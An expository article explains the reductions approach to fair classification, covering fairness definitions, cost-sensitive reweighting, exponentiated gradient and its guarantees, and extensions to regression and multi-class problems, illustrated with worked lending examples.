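# Reductions approaches to fair classification and rich subgroup fairness

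## Classification, protected groups and measures of unfairness

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that tries to limit unfair differences in how automated yes-or-no decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, affect races, sexes and other groups. Deleting race or sex from the data does not achieve this, because other features, such as zip code, often reveal them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject this "fairness through unawareness" for that reason. Researchers instead set a numerical condition on the decisions and look for the most accurate decision rule that meets it.

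The reductions approach finds a classifier that satisfies a fairness condition by using learning algorithms that don't account for fairness. A reduction solves a new problem by converting it into one for which a solver already exists. Here, it repeatedly calls an ordinary learner on reweighted data, choosing the weights so that the result satisfies the fairness condition. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) developed this method for a protected attribute whose groups are fixed in advance. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns and colleagues, 2017), which came out at the same 2018 conference, extended it to huge collections of overlapping groups. The aim was to prevent fairness gerrymandering, in which every race and each sex fares well but some combination of the two does not.

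### A lending example

A bank has records of 200 past borrowers. Each record contains features X (income, payment history and loan size), a protected attribute A (group a or group b), and a label Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. A classifier h is a rule that uses only X to make a decision, 1 to lend and 0 to refuse. X may include A or features closely correlated with it. The bank picks h from a family H, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. The error of h is the probability that h(X) differs from Y.

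Suppose the bank tries out one such rule on its old records, with these (invented) results:

| | Group a | Group b | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Repaid | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Repaid, and h approves | 108 | 21 | 129 |
| Defaulted | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Defaulted, and h approves | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
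| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The rule refuses 21 people who repaid and approves 16 who defaulted, so its error is 37/200, or 18.5%.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate. In symbols, P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) = P(h(X) = 1), and likewise for every other group. The rule in the table violates this requirement because group b's approval rate is 22.5 percentage points below the overall rate and group a's is 7.5 points above it. These gaps are the groups' disparities. Group b's is larger partly because group a has three quarters of the borrowers, which makes the overall rate closer to group a's.

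Equalized odds makes the same comparison among people with the same label. It requires h(X) to be independent of A given Y. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that every group must have the same true positive rate (the share of its repayers who get approved) and the same false positive rate (the share of its defaulters who get approved). The bank's rule fails this test too, because group b is 16 points below the overall true positive rate and 12 points below the overall false positive rate. Applicants from group b are less likely to be approved than applicants from group a, both among those who would repay and among those who would default. Hardt and colleagues also define a looser condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

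### What is wrong with demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds to answer two objections to demographic parity, both of which they trace to Dwork and colleagues (2012).

One problem with demographic parity is that it can hold while a group gets very bad decisions. Suppose the bank judges group a perfectly, approving exactly the 120 who will repay, but approves 40 of the 50 people in group b by lottery. Both approval rates are 80%, so demographic parity holds exactly. But on average the lottery turns away 6 of group b's 30 good borrowers and lends to 16 of its 20 bad ones. This can happen without malice, since a bank with very little data on group b might do hardly better than a lottery. It violates equalized odds, because the true positive rates are 1.0 for group a and 0.8 for group b, and the false positive rates are 0 and 0.8.

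The other objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate classifier. A bank with perfect foresight would approve 80% of group a and 60% of group b, because those are the shares that repay. To satisfy demographic parity with the fewest errors, it would have to lend to ten more people in group b who it knows will default. Equalized odds always allows the perfect classifier, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group.

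That second advantage depends on trusting the label. Loan repayment is fairly objective, but if Y is a prejudiced supervisor's rating, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds by reproducing the prejudice. Demographic parity does not use Y, so it does not have this weakness. Hardt and colleagues concede the more general limit that any test based only on the joint statistics of A, Y and the decision will sometimes give the same result for two situations that differ in how the data arose and that people might judge differently.

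### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has a test roughly similar to demographic parity. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate. If the table above described hiring, the ratio would be 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, well below the 0.8 threshold.

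Agarwal and colleagues call demographic parity a stronger version of the four-fifths rule. That is right for exact parity, but not if the bank allows some disparity, because the rule uses the ratio between selection rates, while disparity is a difference. For two groups of equal size, selection rates of 10% and 4% are each 3 points from the overall rate, but their ratio is 0.4, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 90% and 74% are each 8 points from the overall rate, but their ratio is 0.82, which passes.

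The rule is also less strict than a mathematical constraint. Agencies may act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, and may overlook larger ones that are based on small numbers. An employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it validly predicts job performance. The guidelines cover only employment decisions, and the Justice Department concluded in 2026 that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) violate the Constitution. The Commission plans to rescind its version of the 1978 text, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Workers could still sue over unintended disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the guidelines.

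### Before, during or after training

A bank that wants to repair its rule can change the data before training. Kamiran and Calders's reweighting method gives each record a weight so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. In the example, 80% of group a and 60% of group b repaid. Weighting group a's repayers by 0.9375 and its defaulters by 1.25, and group b's repayers by 1.25 and its defaulters by 0.625, brings the weighted repayment rate to 75% in both groups. Any learner that accepts weights can then train on the result. However, the method does not check the resulting classifier, and in Agarwal and colleagues' tests it often left substantial disparity.

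Other methods add a fairness condition to the training objective of a specific learner. The exact condition is usually hard to optimize, so designers tend to substitute a weaker one, such as zero correlation between the decision and the protected attribute. Agarwal and colleagues object that the resulting guarantees typically depend on strong assumptions about the data, and that each method works only for its own kind of classifier.

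A third option, used by Hardt and colleagues, is to leave the trained classifier alone and adjust its outputs. Their adjusted decision depends only on the original decision (or score) and the person's group. With two groups and a yes-or-no classifier, there are four numbers to choose, which are the probabilities of lending for each combination of group and original decision. Finding the best four is a small linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear.

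For the bank's table, one solution is to take the people in group a whom h approves and refuse one in six of them by lot, and to take the people in group b whom h refuses and approve one in six of those. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 1/3, so equalized odds holds. This is the best possible adjustment if, say, a bad loan costs the bank twice as much as a lost good customer. It is expensive, though. The error goes up from 18.5% to about 27%, which is worse than the 25% the bank would get by approving everyone. (If both kinds of mistake cost the same, approving everyone is in fact the best adjustment available.)

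The example shows both of the method's drawbacks. The bank has to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, and it may not have that information. The method also adjusts an already trained h without using the features again, so it can miss a different classifier in H that is fair and more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues wanted a method that works with any learner, as adjusting the data or the outputs does, but without these drawbacks. Their reductions treat the learner as a black box and search the whole family H for the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint. The user sets how much disparity to allow, and so can pick any point on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The finished classifier needs only X, but the training data must still include the protected attribute. The guarantee of finding the most accurate fair classifier is subject to errors from limited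 data and computing time, and it holds only if the learner perfectly solves the problems it is given.

### Costs, oracles and randomized classifiers

The job that the reduction hands to the learner is cost-sensitive classification. Each training example i comes with two numbers: C0, the cost of labelling it 0, and C1, the cost of labelling it 1. The learner looks for the classifier in H with the lowest total cost,

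Σᵢ [ h(Xᵢ)·C1ᵢ + (1 − h(Xᵢ))·C0ᵢ ].

Few people have software for this problem as stated, but many learners accept weighted examples, and the two problems are the same. Whatever h does with an example, it incurs at least the smaller of the two costs. If it picks the dearer label, it incurs an additional |C0 − C1|. The total cost is therefore

Σᵢ min(C0ᵢ, C1ᵢ) + Σᵢ |C0ᵢ − C1ᵢ| · 1{h picks the dearer label for i},

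where 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first sum does not depend on h, so the learner can ignore it. The second is an ordinary weighted classification error, in which each example has weight |C0 − C1| and its target is the cheaper label.

With no fairness constraint, a mistake has a cost of 1 and a correct label has a cost of 0. Every weight is then 1, every target is the true label, and the problem is plain error minimization. Now suppose the reduction subtracts 0.4 from C1, the cost of approval, for everyone in group b to raise the group's approval rate. A repayer in group b has C0 = 1 and C1 = −0.4, so the target is still 1 but the weight rises to 1.4. A defaulter in group b has C0 = 0 and C1 = 0.6, so the target is still 0 but the weight drops to 0.6. If the reduction subtracts 1.4 instead, the defaulter's C1 becomes −0.4, so the target switches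 to 1 and the learner trains on this person as if they had repaid the loan, with weight 0.4. The learner needs only a list of targets and weights, and no information about groups or fairness. The amount to subtract comes from a Lagrangian, a formula that adds a penalty for each constraint violation to the error.

The theory assumes an oracle, a learning algorithm that solves the cost-sensitive problem exactly, for any costs, in a single call. Real learners do not meet this assumption. Logistic regression, for example, minimizes a smooth substitute for the weighted error and may not return the rule with the lowest weighted error. Theorems that assume an oracle therefore describe the reduction with an ideal learner, and experiments are needed to find out how closely real learners match them.

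The reduction searches for a randomized classifier, which is a probability distribution Q over the classifiers in H. For each decision, the bank draws one classifier from Q and applies it. The error of Q and its approval rates, overall and in each group, are the averages of its members' values, weighted by their probabilities. Randomizing therefore makes available combinations of error and disparity between those of the single rules. Suppose H contained only the rule in the table, with error 0.185 and a largest disparity of 0.225, and the rule that approves everyone, with error 0.25 and no disparity. If the bank wants every disparity to be at most 0.10, approving everyone is the only single rule that qualifies. But a randomized classifier that draws the first rule with probability 4/9 has a largest disparity of exactly 0.10 and an error of about 0.221. Unlike the lottery in Hardt and colleagues'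 method, this one has the same odds for every applicant, so the bank doesn't need to know anyone's group to run it.

A randomized classifier can also give different answers to two applicants with identical features. A bank that finds this unacceptable has to use one fixed rule, which Agarwal and colleagues note may be less accurate or modestly violate the fairness constraint.

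## Turning a fairness constraint into costs on individual examples

In the lending example, the reduction lowered the cost of approving people in group b by an arbitrary amount. Agarwal and colleagues derive such amounts from the fairness condition itself. They write the condition as a set of linear constraints, assign a penalty for violating each one, and calculate how much these penalties raise or lower the cost of approving each person.

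### Fairness as linear constraints

The general form is

Mμ(h) ≤ c.

Here μ(h) is a list of averages that depend on the classifier h, M is a matrix of fixed numbers that combines them, and c lists the upper limit on each combination. Each entry μⱼ(h) is the average of a quantity gⱼ(X, A, Y, h(X)) between 0 and 1, taken over the people in an event Eⱼ, such as "belongs to group a". The event may depend on a person's features X, group A and label Y, but not on h.

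For demographic parity, the quantity being averaged is the decision itself. With two groups there are three averages: the groups' approval rates μ_a and μ_b, and the overall rate μ_⋆. Each group's rate must equal the overall rate, and each of these two equalities can be written as two inequalities, which gives four constraints. The three middle columns of this table are M, and the last column gives Mμ(h) for the bank's rule, whose approval rates were 0.80 and 0.50 for the two groups and 0.725 overall.

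| Limit on | μ_a | μ_b | μ_⋆ | Bank's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a above the overall rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.075 |
| Group a below the overall rate | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.075 |
| Group b above the overall rate | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.225 |
| Group b below the overall rate | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.225 |

Under exact parity, every entry of c is 0. If the bank allows disparities of up to 0.10, every entry is 0.10, and the rule violates only the last constraint.

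Equalized odds repeats the construction for each label. Two groups then give six averages and eight constraints, and the rate for group a's repayers has to match the rate for all repayers. (The formula for M printed in the 2018 paper omits the condition that the labels match, but the paper's cost formula is correct.)

### From constraints to costs

The next step is to combine error and unfairness in one number, the Lagrangian:

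L(h, λ) = err(h) + λᵀ(Mμ(h) − c).

The list λ contains one nonnegative multiplier for each constraint. The second term is the sum, over all constraints, of the multiplier times the amount by which h exceeds the limit. We take the multipliers as given for now. The reduction finds them by exponentiated gradient or grid search.

The error on n training records is already an average over people. The group averages can be written the same way. If p_a is the share of records in group a, then

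μ_a(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)·1{Aᵢ = a}/p_a and μ_⋆(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ).

The division by p_a is there because group a has only n·p_a members. Now let λ_a stand for the multiplier on group a being too high minus the multiplier on its being too low, so that λ_a can have either sign. The term λᵀc does not depend on h and can be dropped. What remains of the penalty is

Σ_a λ_a(μ_a(h) − μ_⋆(h)) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)·[λ_{Aᵢ}/p_{Aᵢ} − Σ_a λ_a].

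The bracket is a fixed amount for each group, and it counts only when h approves person i. Minimizing the Lagrangian over h is therefore cost-sensitive classification with the costs

C0ᵢ = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 0},
C1ᵢ = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 1} + λ_{Aᵢ}/p_{Aᵢ} − Σ_a λ_a.

For equalized odds, each combination of group and label has its own multiplier. C0 stays the same, and the cost of approval becomes

C1ᵢ = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 1} + λ_(Aᵢ,Yᵢ)/p_(Aᵢ,Yᵢ) − Σ_a λ_(a,Yᵢ)/p_(⋆,Yᵢ),

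where p_(a,y) is the share of all records with group a and label y, and p_(⋆,y) is the share with label y.

The error terms can weight the two kinds of mistake differently. If a bank loses twice as much by approving someone who defaults as by refusing someone who would have repaid, it can set the error terms for those mistakes to 1 and 0.5, respectively. The fairness terms do not change.

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, computes the demographic-parity costs from this formula. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that the learner Fairlearn calls needs only methods for fitting and predicting.

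### A worked example

Consider another lender, where group a is the minority, with 25% of the records, and group b has 75%. Suppose λ_a = −0.1 and λ_b = 0. This puts a price of 0.1 on group a's approval rate being below the overall rate, and no price on group b's disparity. The cost of approving someone changes by

−0.1/0.25 − (−0.1) = −0.3 in group a, and 0/0.75 − (−0.1) = +0.1 in group b.

A repayer in group a now has C0 = 1 and C1 = −0.3, which gives a weight of 1.3. The same calculation gives the other three weights:

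| | Change in cost of approval | Weight of a repayer | Weight of a defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Group b | +0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Approving one more person in group a raises that group's rate by 4/n and the overall rate by 1/n, so it closes the gap by 3/n. With a multiplier of 0.1, this lowers the cost of approving that person by 0.3/n. Approving one more person in group b raises the overall rate but not group a's, which widens the gap by 1/n and adds 0.1/n to the cost, so group b's costs change even though its multiplier is zero. Weighted by group size, the changes cancel out, since 0.25 × (−0.3) + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0, so approving everyone, which leaves no gap, has the same total cost as before.

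If the cost of approval changes by δ, with δ between −1 and 1, a repayer's weight becomes 1 − δ and a defaulter's becomes 1 + δ. Changes outside that range flip some labels. In the lending example, λ_a = −0.4 changes the cost by −1.2 in group a and +0.4 in group b, so a defaulter in group a becomes a training example for approval, with weight 0.2. If λ_a = −1.2 instead, the cost of approval rises by 1.2 in group b. A repayer there has C1 = 1.2 and C0 = 1, and becomes a training example for refusal, also with weight 0.2.

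Kamiran and Calders's reweighting is one fixed setting of the equalized-odds costs, while the reduction can try other settings. In the first bank's data, reweighting amounts to raising the cost of approval by 0.0625 for group a's repayers and 0.25 for its defaulters, and lowering it by 0.25 for group b's repayers and 0.375 for its defaulters. Kamiran and Calders were aiming at demographic parity, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the demographic-parity costs cannot produce these weights.

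### What the costs do to the decisions

Suppose a learner could choose any rule and knew each applicant's true chance of repaying. With no fairness constraint, it would approve everyone whose chance is above 0.5. With the costs in the table, the threshold is 0.35 for applicants known to be in group a and 0.55 for those known to be in group b. If the features do not include the group, the threshold is 0.55 − 0.2·P(A = a | X), which falls as the applicant's features make membership in group a more likely. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves more generally that, with several protected attributes, costs that vary with a person's features still lead to the most accurate fair rule.

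A classifier can therefore reduce a disparity without being given anyone's group, by estimating the group from the features. As a side effect, a member of group b whose features are typical of group a also gets the lower threshold.

In practice, most learners replace the error count with a smooth loss, and the order of the steps then matters. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, studied methods that subtract a multiple of a smooth fairness term from a smooth error term. They found that the multiplier can have an upper limit, beyond which the objective can fall without bound and has no minimum. Even below that limit, minimizing the smooth objective gives the right decisions only if the two losses match in certain ways. For demographic parity, one condition is that both losses have the same gap between their slopes for positive and negative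 cases at the decision boundary.

The reduction prevents the objective from decreasing without bound by turning each pair of costs into a label and a non-negative weight before the learner applies its loss. If any rule were allowed, weighted logistic regression would put every applicant on the correct side of the threshold. If only some rules are allowed, such as linear ones, it may not find the one with the lowest cost.

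### Which definitions fit

Several other definitions fit the form Mμ(h) ≤ c. Equal opportunity keeps only the equalized-odds constraints for repayers. Overall accuracy equality, which requires the same error rate in every group, uses 1{h(X) = Y} in place of h(X). Agarwal and colleagues also list treatment equality, under which every group has the same ratio of false negatives to false positives, but a ratio is not linear in the decisions. The definition does fit if the user fixes the ratio at some number r, because the condition becomes "false negatives minus r times false positives equals zero", which is linear.

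Predictive parity does not fit. It requires that the same share of the people h approves repay in every group. Under the bank's rule, the shares are 108/120, or 90%, in group a and 21/25, or 84%, in group b. The average for group b is taken over the event "in group b and approved by h", which depends on h, so no fixed cost can be attached to a person. Approving one more repayer in group b raises the share from 21/25 to 22/26, or by 0.6 percentage points. Under a stricter rule that approved five people there, four of them repayers, the same approval would raise the share from 4/5 to 5/6, or by 3.3 percentage points.

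Randomizing between two rules also doesn't average their shares. Approving all of group b gives a share of 60%, and an even mixture of that rule with the bank's gives 68%, not the midpoint of 72%. Calibration fails for the same reason as predictive parity. It requires the share who repay among people with a given predicted score to equal that score, and the classifier determines who gets that score.

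There is a way around this, but it has a drawback. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, observed that these definitions are quotients of linear expressions, and that a quotient is easy to handle once its upper and lower limits are fixed numbers. Suppose the bank requires that at least 85% of the people it approves in each group repay. Each approved repayer then counts +0.15 and each approved defaulter −0.85, and each group's total must be at least zero. Group a's total is 6, while group b falls just short at −0.25. Because the amounts per person are fixed, a reduction could use them.

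The drawback is that nobody knows in advance which target is best, so Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, search over a grid of targets and solve a linear program for each. They also require a minimum approval rate, because a rule that approves nobody in a group would meet the constraint trivially. Like Hardt and colleagues' method, theirs adjusts the outputs of an existing model and requires each person's group membership.

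The reduction can also impose several definitions at once. If they contradict each other, however, its guarantees become vacuous.

### Fair regression

Lenders and colleges often want a score that a person will use in making the decision. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extended the reduction to predictors f that return a number between 0 and 1. Demographic parity now means that the whole distribution of scores is the same in every group:

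P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every threshold z.

Any yes-or-no rule that applies a single cutoff to such scores also satisfies demographic parity. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many constraints, one for each z between 0 and 1.

The reduction therefore keeps only N evenly spaced thresholds and rounds each score down to the nearest one. If the loss is bounded and changes no faster than the prediction or the label does, the best rounded predictor has a loss at most 1/N higher than the best unrounded one, and it satisfies the constraints at every threshold, not just the N that the reduction keeps.

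Each threshold z then becomes a yes-or-no decision about whether the score is at least z. The cost of answering yes is N times the change in loss when the prediction moves from just below z to just above it. For the squared loss (y − u)²/2, where u is the prediction, this cost is z − y, apart from rounding. If a student's true grade is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost of yes is −0.3 at the threshold 0.3 and +0.3 at the threshold 0.9. The total cost is lowest when the answers are yes up to 0.6 and no above it, which is the same as predicting 0.6. The fairness terms are the same as in classification, except that each threshold has its own multipliers and the terms are multiplied by N.

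This creates N copies of every record. With the 40 thresholds used in the experiments, about 10,000 students become about 400,000 examples, and this version was run only on the three smallest data sets. The paper's shortcut is to find the score with the lowest adjusted cost for each record and fit an ordinary least-squares regression to those scores. This needs only one copy of each record, but it is a heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

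In tests on income, law school and crime data, the method greatly reduced disparity, mostly with little increase in loss, although the trade-off was steeper on the crime data. The shortcuts mostly did as well as the full version and ran much faster. But on the full income data, the older classification reduction did slightly better, even though it enforces parity at only one threshold. The authors attribute the difference to the shortcuts.

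A second condition, bounded group loss, requires the average loss in each group to stay below a set limit. It needs no thresholds. The Lagrangian multiplies the weight of everyone in group a by 1 + λ_a/p_a, and any learner that accepts weights can minimize the result. Unlike a requirement of equal accuracy, bounded group loss gives no reason to make predictions worse for the group that is easiest to predict. If the condition is impossible to satisfy, the lender learns that it needs more data or better features for some group.

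The reduction moves the computational difficulty of fair regression into the oracle. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) shows that finding a single predictor within a parity limit is NP-hard even with one threshold and no loss to minimize, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) keeps the grid of thresholds but uses it to adjust predictions after training. Finding the adjustment is a smooth convex problem, which can be solved efficiently, and the method does not require the protected attribute at prediction time.

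### More than two classes, and language models

When there are more than two possible decisions, there are several possible mistakes, so one cost for "yes" is not enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, write the constraints in terms of each group's confusion matrix, a table of how often people of each true class receive each prediction. The multipliers produce a table of rewards for each group. Before the fairness adjustment, a correct prediction has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0.

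The model trains on the loss

−Σᵢ M′(y, i)·log qᵢ(x),

where y is the true class, qᵢ(x) is the model's predicted probability of class i, and M′ is the reward table plus a constant. With no fairness adjustment and no constant, this is cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural networks. The constant keeps every entry positive without changing which class has the highest expected reward. It does the job that flipping labels does in the two-class case.

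Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact minimizer of this loss picks the right class for given multipliers, but their algorithm takes only a limited number of training steps before it updates the multipliers. On one two-class data set and three with at least four classes, it generally achieved better trade-offs than other methods that act during training. Because the 2018 reduction handles only two classes, they did not test it, even on the two-class data set, where it could have run. It is therefore unknown whether the new loss improves on the old costs there.

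In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) applied the unchanged reduction to a small classifier built on a language model's answers. They prompted Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o for the probability of each combination of label and group, and used those probabilities as features for logistic regression. On a census income task this gave 4 features, compared with 97 in the original table and 4,096 in the internal representation of the smallest Llama model. The method also works with models whose weights are secret, if the company reveals the output token probabilities.

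With small training sets, the prompted features gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the internal representations, and sometimes better than the original table. In most tasks the results got worse when Xian and colleagues stopped asking the language model about the group. The threshold formula above explains why, since the best rule needs an estimate of the probability that the applicant belongs to each group. They had removed sex and race from the income data, so the classifier was relying on the language model's guesses about them. A lender that may not use race in its decisions would need to find out whether it may use such a guess.

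## Finding the best randomized classifier by exponentiated gradient

The cost formulas turn any given multipliers into a weighted learning problem. To find good multipliers, Agarwal and colleagues use exponentiated gradient, which they analyze as a game. The algorithm repeatedly increases the multipliers on whichever constraints the latest classifier violates and retrains, then averages the resulting classifiers.

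### The game

In this zero-sum game, one player picks a randomized classifier Q to minimize the Lagrangian L(Q, λ), and the other picks the multipliers λ to maximize it. The Lagrangian is the error of Q plus the penalties. If Q meets every constraint, the second player can do no better than to set every multiplier to zero, which leaves only the error. If Q violates a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier increases the Lagrangian.

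With no cap on the multipliers, even a tiny violation could carry an unlimited penalty. The algorithm requires finite multipliers, so their sum is capped at B. If Q exceeds its most violated limit by v, the highest possible penalty is B·v. A violation can still reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty, but a larger B makes this less likely.

An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (Q, λ) from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. One always exists here because the payment is linear in Q and in λ. A game restricted to single classifiers may have no equilibrium, which is a second reason to allow randomized classifiers.

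Take the earlier bank that has only two rules, and allows disparities of up to 0.10. The rule in the table has an error of 0.185 and exceeds one limit by 0.125, because group b's approval rate is too low. Approving everyone has an error of 0.25 and is 0.10 inside every limit. If the price on group b's shortfall is λ and the other prices are zero, the two rules cost

0.185 + 0.125λ and 0.25 − 0.10λ.

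The two values are equal, at about 0.221, when λ is about 0.289. The rule in the table has the lower value when λ is smaller, and approving everyone does when λ is larger. At the crossover, the classifier player can mix the two rules without raising the value. Drawing the first rule with probability 4/9 puts group b exactly at its limit, so the other player can't gain by changing λ. This is the same mixture as before, and the value equals its error.

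### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are the training records, the constraints with their limits ĉ, the cap B, a target accuracy ν and a learning rate η. The algorithm keeps a score θₖ for each constraint k, starting at 0. In round t it does the following:

1. It sets the multipliers to λₖ = B·exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θₖ′)), where the sum runs over all the constraints. The 1 in the denominator acts as a dummy constraint whose score stays at 0. It takes up the unused part of B, so the real multipliers can add up to less than B.
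2. It computes the costs for these multipliers and calls the oracle once. The result is hₜ, the best response to the current prices. A single classifier is enough, because no mixture can cost less than its cheapest member.
3. It averages. Q̂ gives equal probability to each of h₁, …, hₜ (a classifier that came up twice counts twice), and λ̂ is the average of the multipliers so far.
4. It measures how much each player could gain by abandoning the average. For the multiplier player, the best alternative is to put all of B on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if Q̂ violates none. For the classifier player, finding the best alternative to Q̂ takes a second oracle call, with the costs for λ̂. If the larger of the two gains, νₜ, is at most ν, the algorithm returns Q̂ and λ̂.
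5. Otherwise it adds η times the amount by which hₜ exceeds limit k to θₖ, or subtracts η times the amount by which hₜ stays inside it. Because the scores go through an exponential, each addition multiplies the constraint's share of B, relative to the dummy's.

In a run for the bank with B = 1 and η = 1, all four multipliers start at 0.2. The penalties for a group's rate being too high and too low cancel out, so the oracle solves the ordinary learning problem and returns the rule in the table. It returns the same rule for the next three rounds, while the multiplier on group b's shortfall rises to 0.38. In round five, approving everyone gives a lower total of error and penalties. The oracle returns that rule for seven rounds, until the penalty has dropped enough for it to return the first rule again in round twelve.

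The latest classifier keeps changing from round to round, but the average converges. After eleven rounds, Q̂ draws the rule in the table with probability 4/11 and has an error of 0.226 and a largest disparity of 0.082. The gap νₜ is about 0.05, mostly because λ̂ still puts some weight on the three constraints that don't affect the solution. Over many more rounds, the probability of drawing the rule approaches 4/9.

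### Why average play approaches equilibrium

The argument goes back to a scheme that Freund and Schapire published in 1996. It rests on the multiplier player's regret, which is the difference between what the best fixed λ would have earned over T rounds and what the changing multipliers did earn. For exponentiated gradient, the regret is at most

ζ = B·log(|K| + 1)/η + ηρ²BT,

whatever classifiers the other player picks. Here |K| is the number of constraints, log is the natural logarithm, and ρ is the furthest that any classifier in H can be from a limit, on either side of it.

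For any fixed λ, this gives

L(Q̂, λ) = average of L(hₜ, λ)
≤ average of L(hₜ, λₜ) + ζ/T
≤ average of L(Q̂, λₜ) + ζ/T
= L(Q̂, λ̂) + ζ/T.

The two equalities hold because L is linear. The first inequality is the regret bound, and the second holds because hₜ minimizes L against λₜ, so Q̂ cannot achieve a lower value. The multiplier player can therefore gain at most ζ/T by switching from λ̂ to any other λ. By a similar argument, the classifier player can gain at most ζ/T by switching from Q̂.

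Theorem 1 is this result written out. After t rounds,

νₜ ≤ B·log(|K| + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²B.

The first term shrinks as the number of rounds grows, while the second stays fixed and reflects how far the Lagrange multipliers overshoot with each update. A smaller η reduces the overshoot but makes the multipliers slower to reach the right level. With η = ν/(2ρ²B), each term equals ν/2 after 4ρ²B²·log(|K| + 1)/ν² rounds, so the algorithm stops by then.

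### What the bounds amount to in numbers

For both demographic parity and equalized odds, ρ is at most 2. Demographic parity with two groups has four constraints, so the limit on rounds is 16B²·log(5)/ν². Equalized odds has eight, which changes log(5) to log(9). When the algorithm stops, the training error of Q̂ is within 2ν of the best that any mixture can achieve within the limits. Its disparities on the training data can exceed the limits by up to (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.01, this gives:

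| | B = 10 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds allowed, demographic parity | 26 million | 2.6 billion |
| Rounds allowed, equalized odds | 35 million | 3.5 billion |
| Possible excess disparity | 0.102 | 0.0102 |
| Possible excess error | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A slack of 0.102 is as large as the whole disparity the bank was willing to accept. Reducing it tenfold multiplies the number of allowed rounds by a hundred.

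These are worst-case bounds, and some are easy to tighten. The 1 in (1 + 2ν)/B is the proof's upper limit on how much a classifier could reduce its error by violating the constraints. With the bank's two rules, the reduction is at most 0.221 − 0.185 = 0.036, so for B = 10 the same proof limits the excess disparity to less than 0.006. The value ρ = 2 is also larger than necessary. If the bank allows disparities of 0.10, no classifier can be more than 1.1 from a limit, so ρ can be 1.1, which reduces the 26 million rounds to 8 million.

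The number of constraints matters much less than B or ν. Going from two groups to a thousand makes the bound for demographic parity less than five times as large, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. This helps extensions that add many constraints. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) uses the same kind of game with a constraint for every combination of group and predicted class, and can combine several fairness definitions.

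### Limited data and the smallest group

So far the guarantee concerns the training records. Theorem 2 extends it to the population they came from. If Q* is the most accurate randomized classifier that meets the original limits c in the population, then with high probability

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(n^−α),
violation of constraint k: (Mμ(Q̂))ₖ ≤ cₖ + (1 + 2ν)/B + Σⱼ |Mₖⱼ|·Õ(nⱼ^−α).

Here n is the number of records and nⱼ is the number that count toward the average μⱼ, such as the members of group a. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent α describes how quickly the family H becomes less able to fit random labels as the data grow, and is 1/2 for most common families. The theorem also requires the algorithm to loosen each limit slightly, from cₖ to ĉₖ, because sampling error could otherwise make Q* look unfair on the training data and rule it out.

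Optimizing far beyond the precision of the data gains little, so Theorem 3 sets ν proportional to n^(−α) and B proportional to n^α, where n is the sample size. As n grows, the optimization errors then shrink at least as fast as the statistical errors. The number of rounds is at most on the order of ρ²·n^(4α)·log|K|, so when α = 1/2, doubling the data quadruples this limit.

The error term depends on all n records, but the fairness term for a group depends only on that group's records. The bank can add a million borrowers from group a without learning anything more about its approval rate in group b. The smallest group usually has the loosest guarantee. With α = 1/2, making that guarantee twice as tight takes four times as many records from that group.

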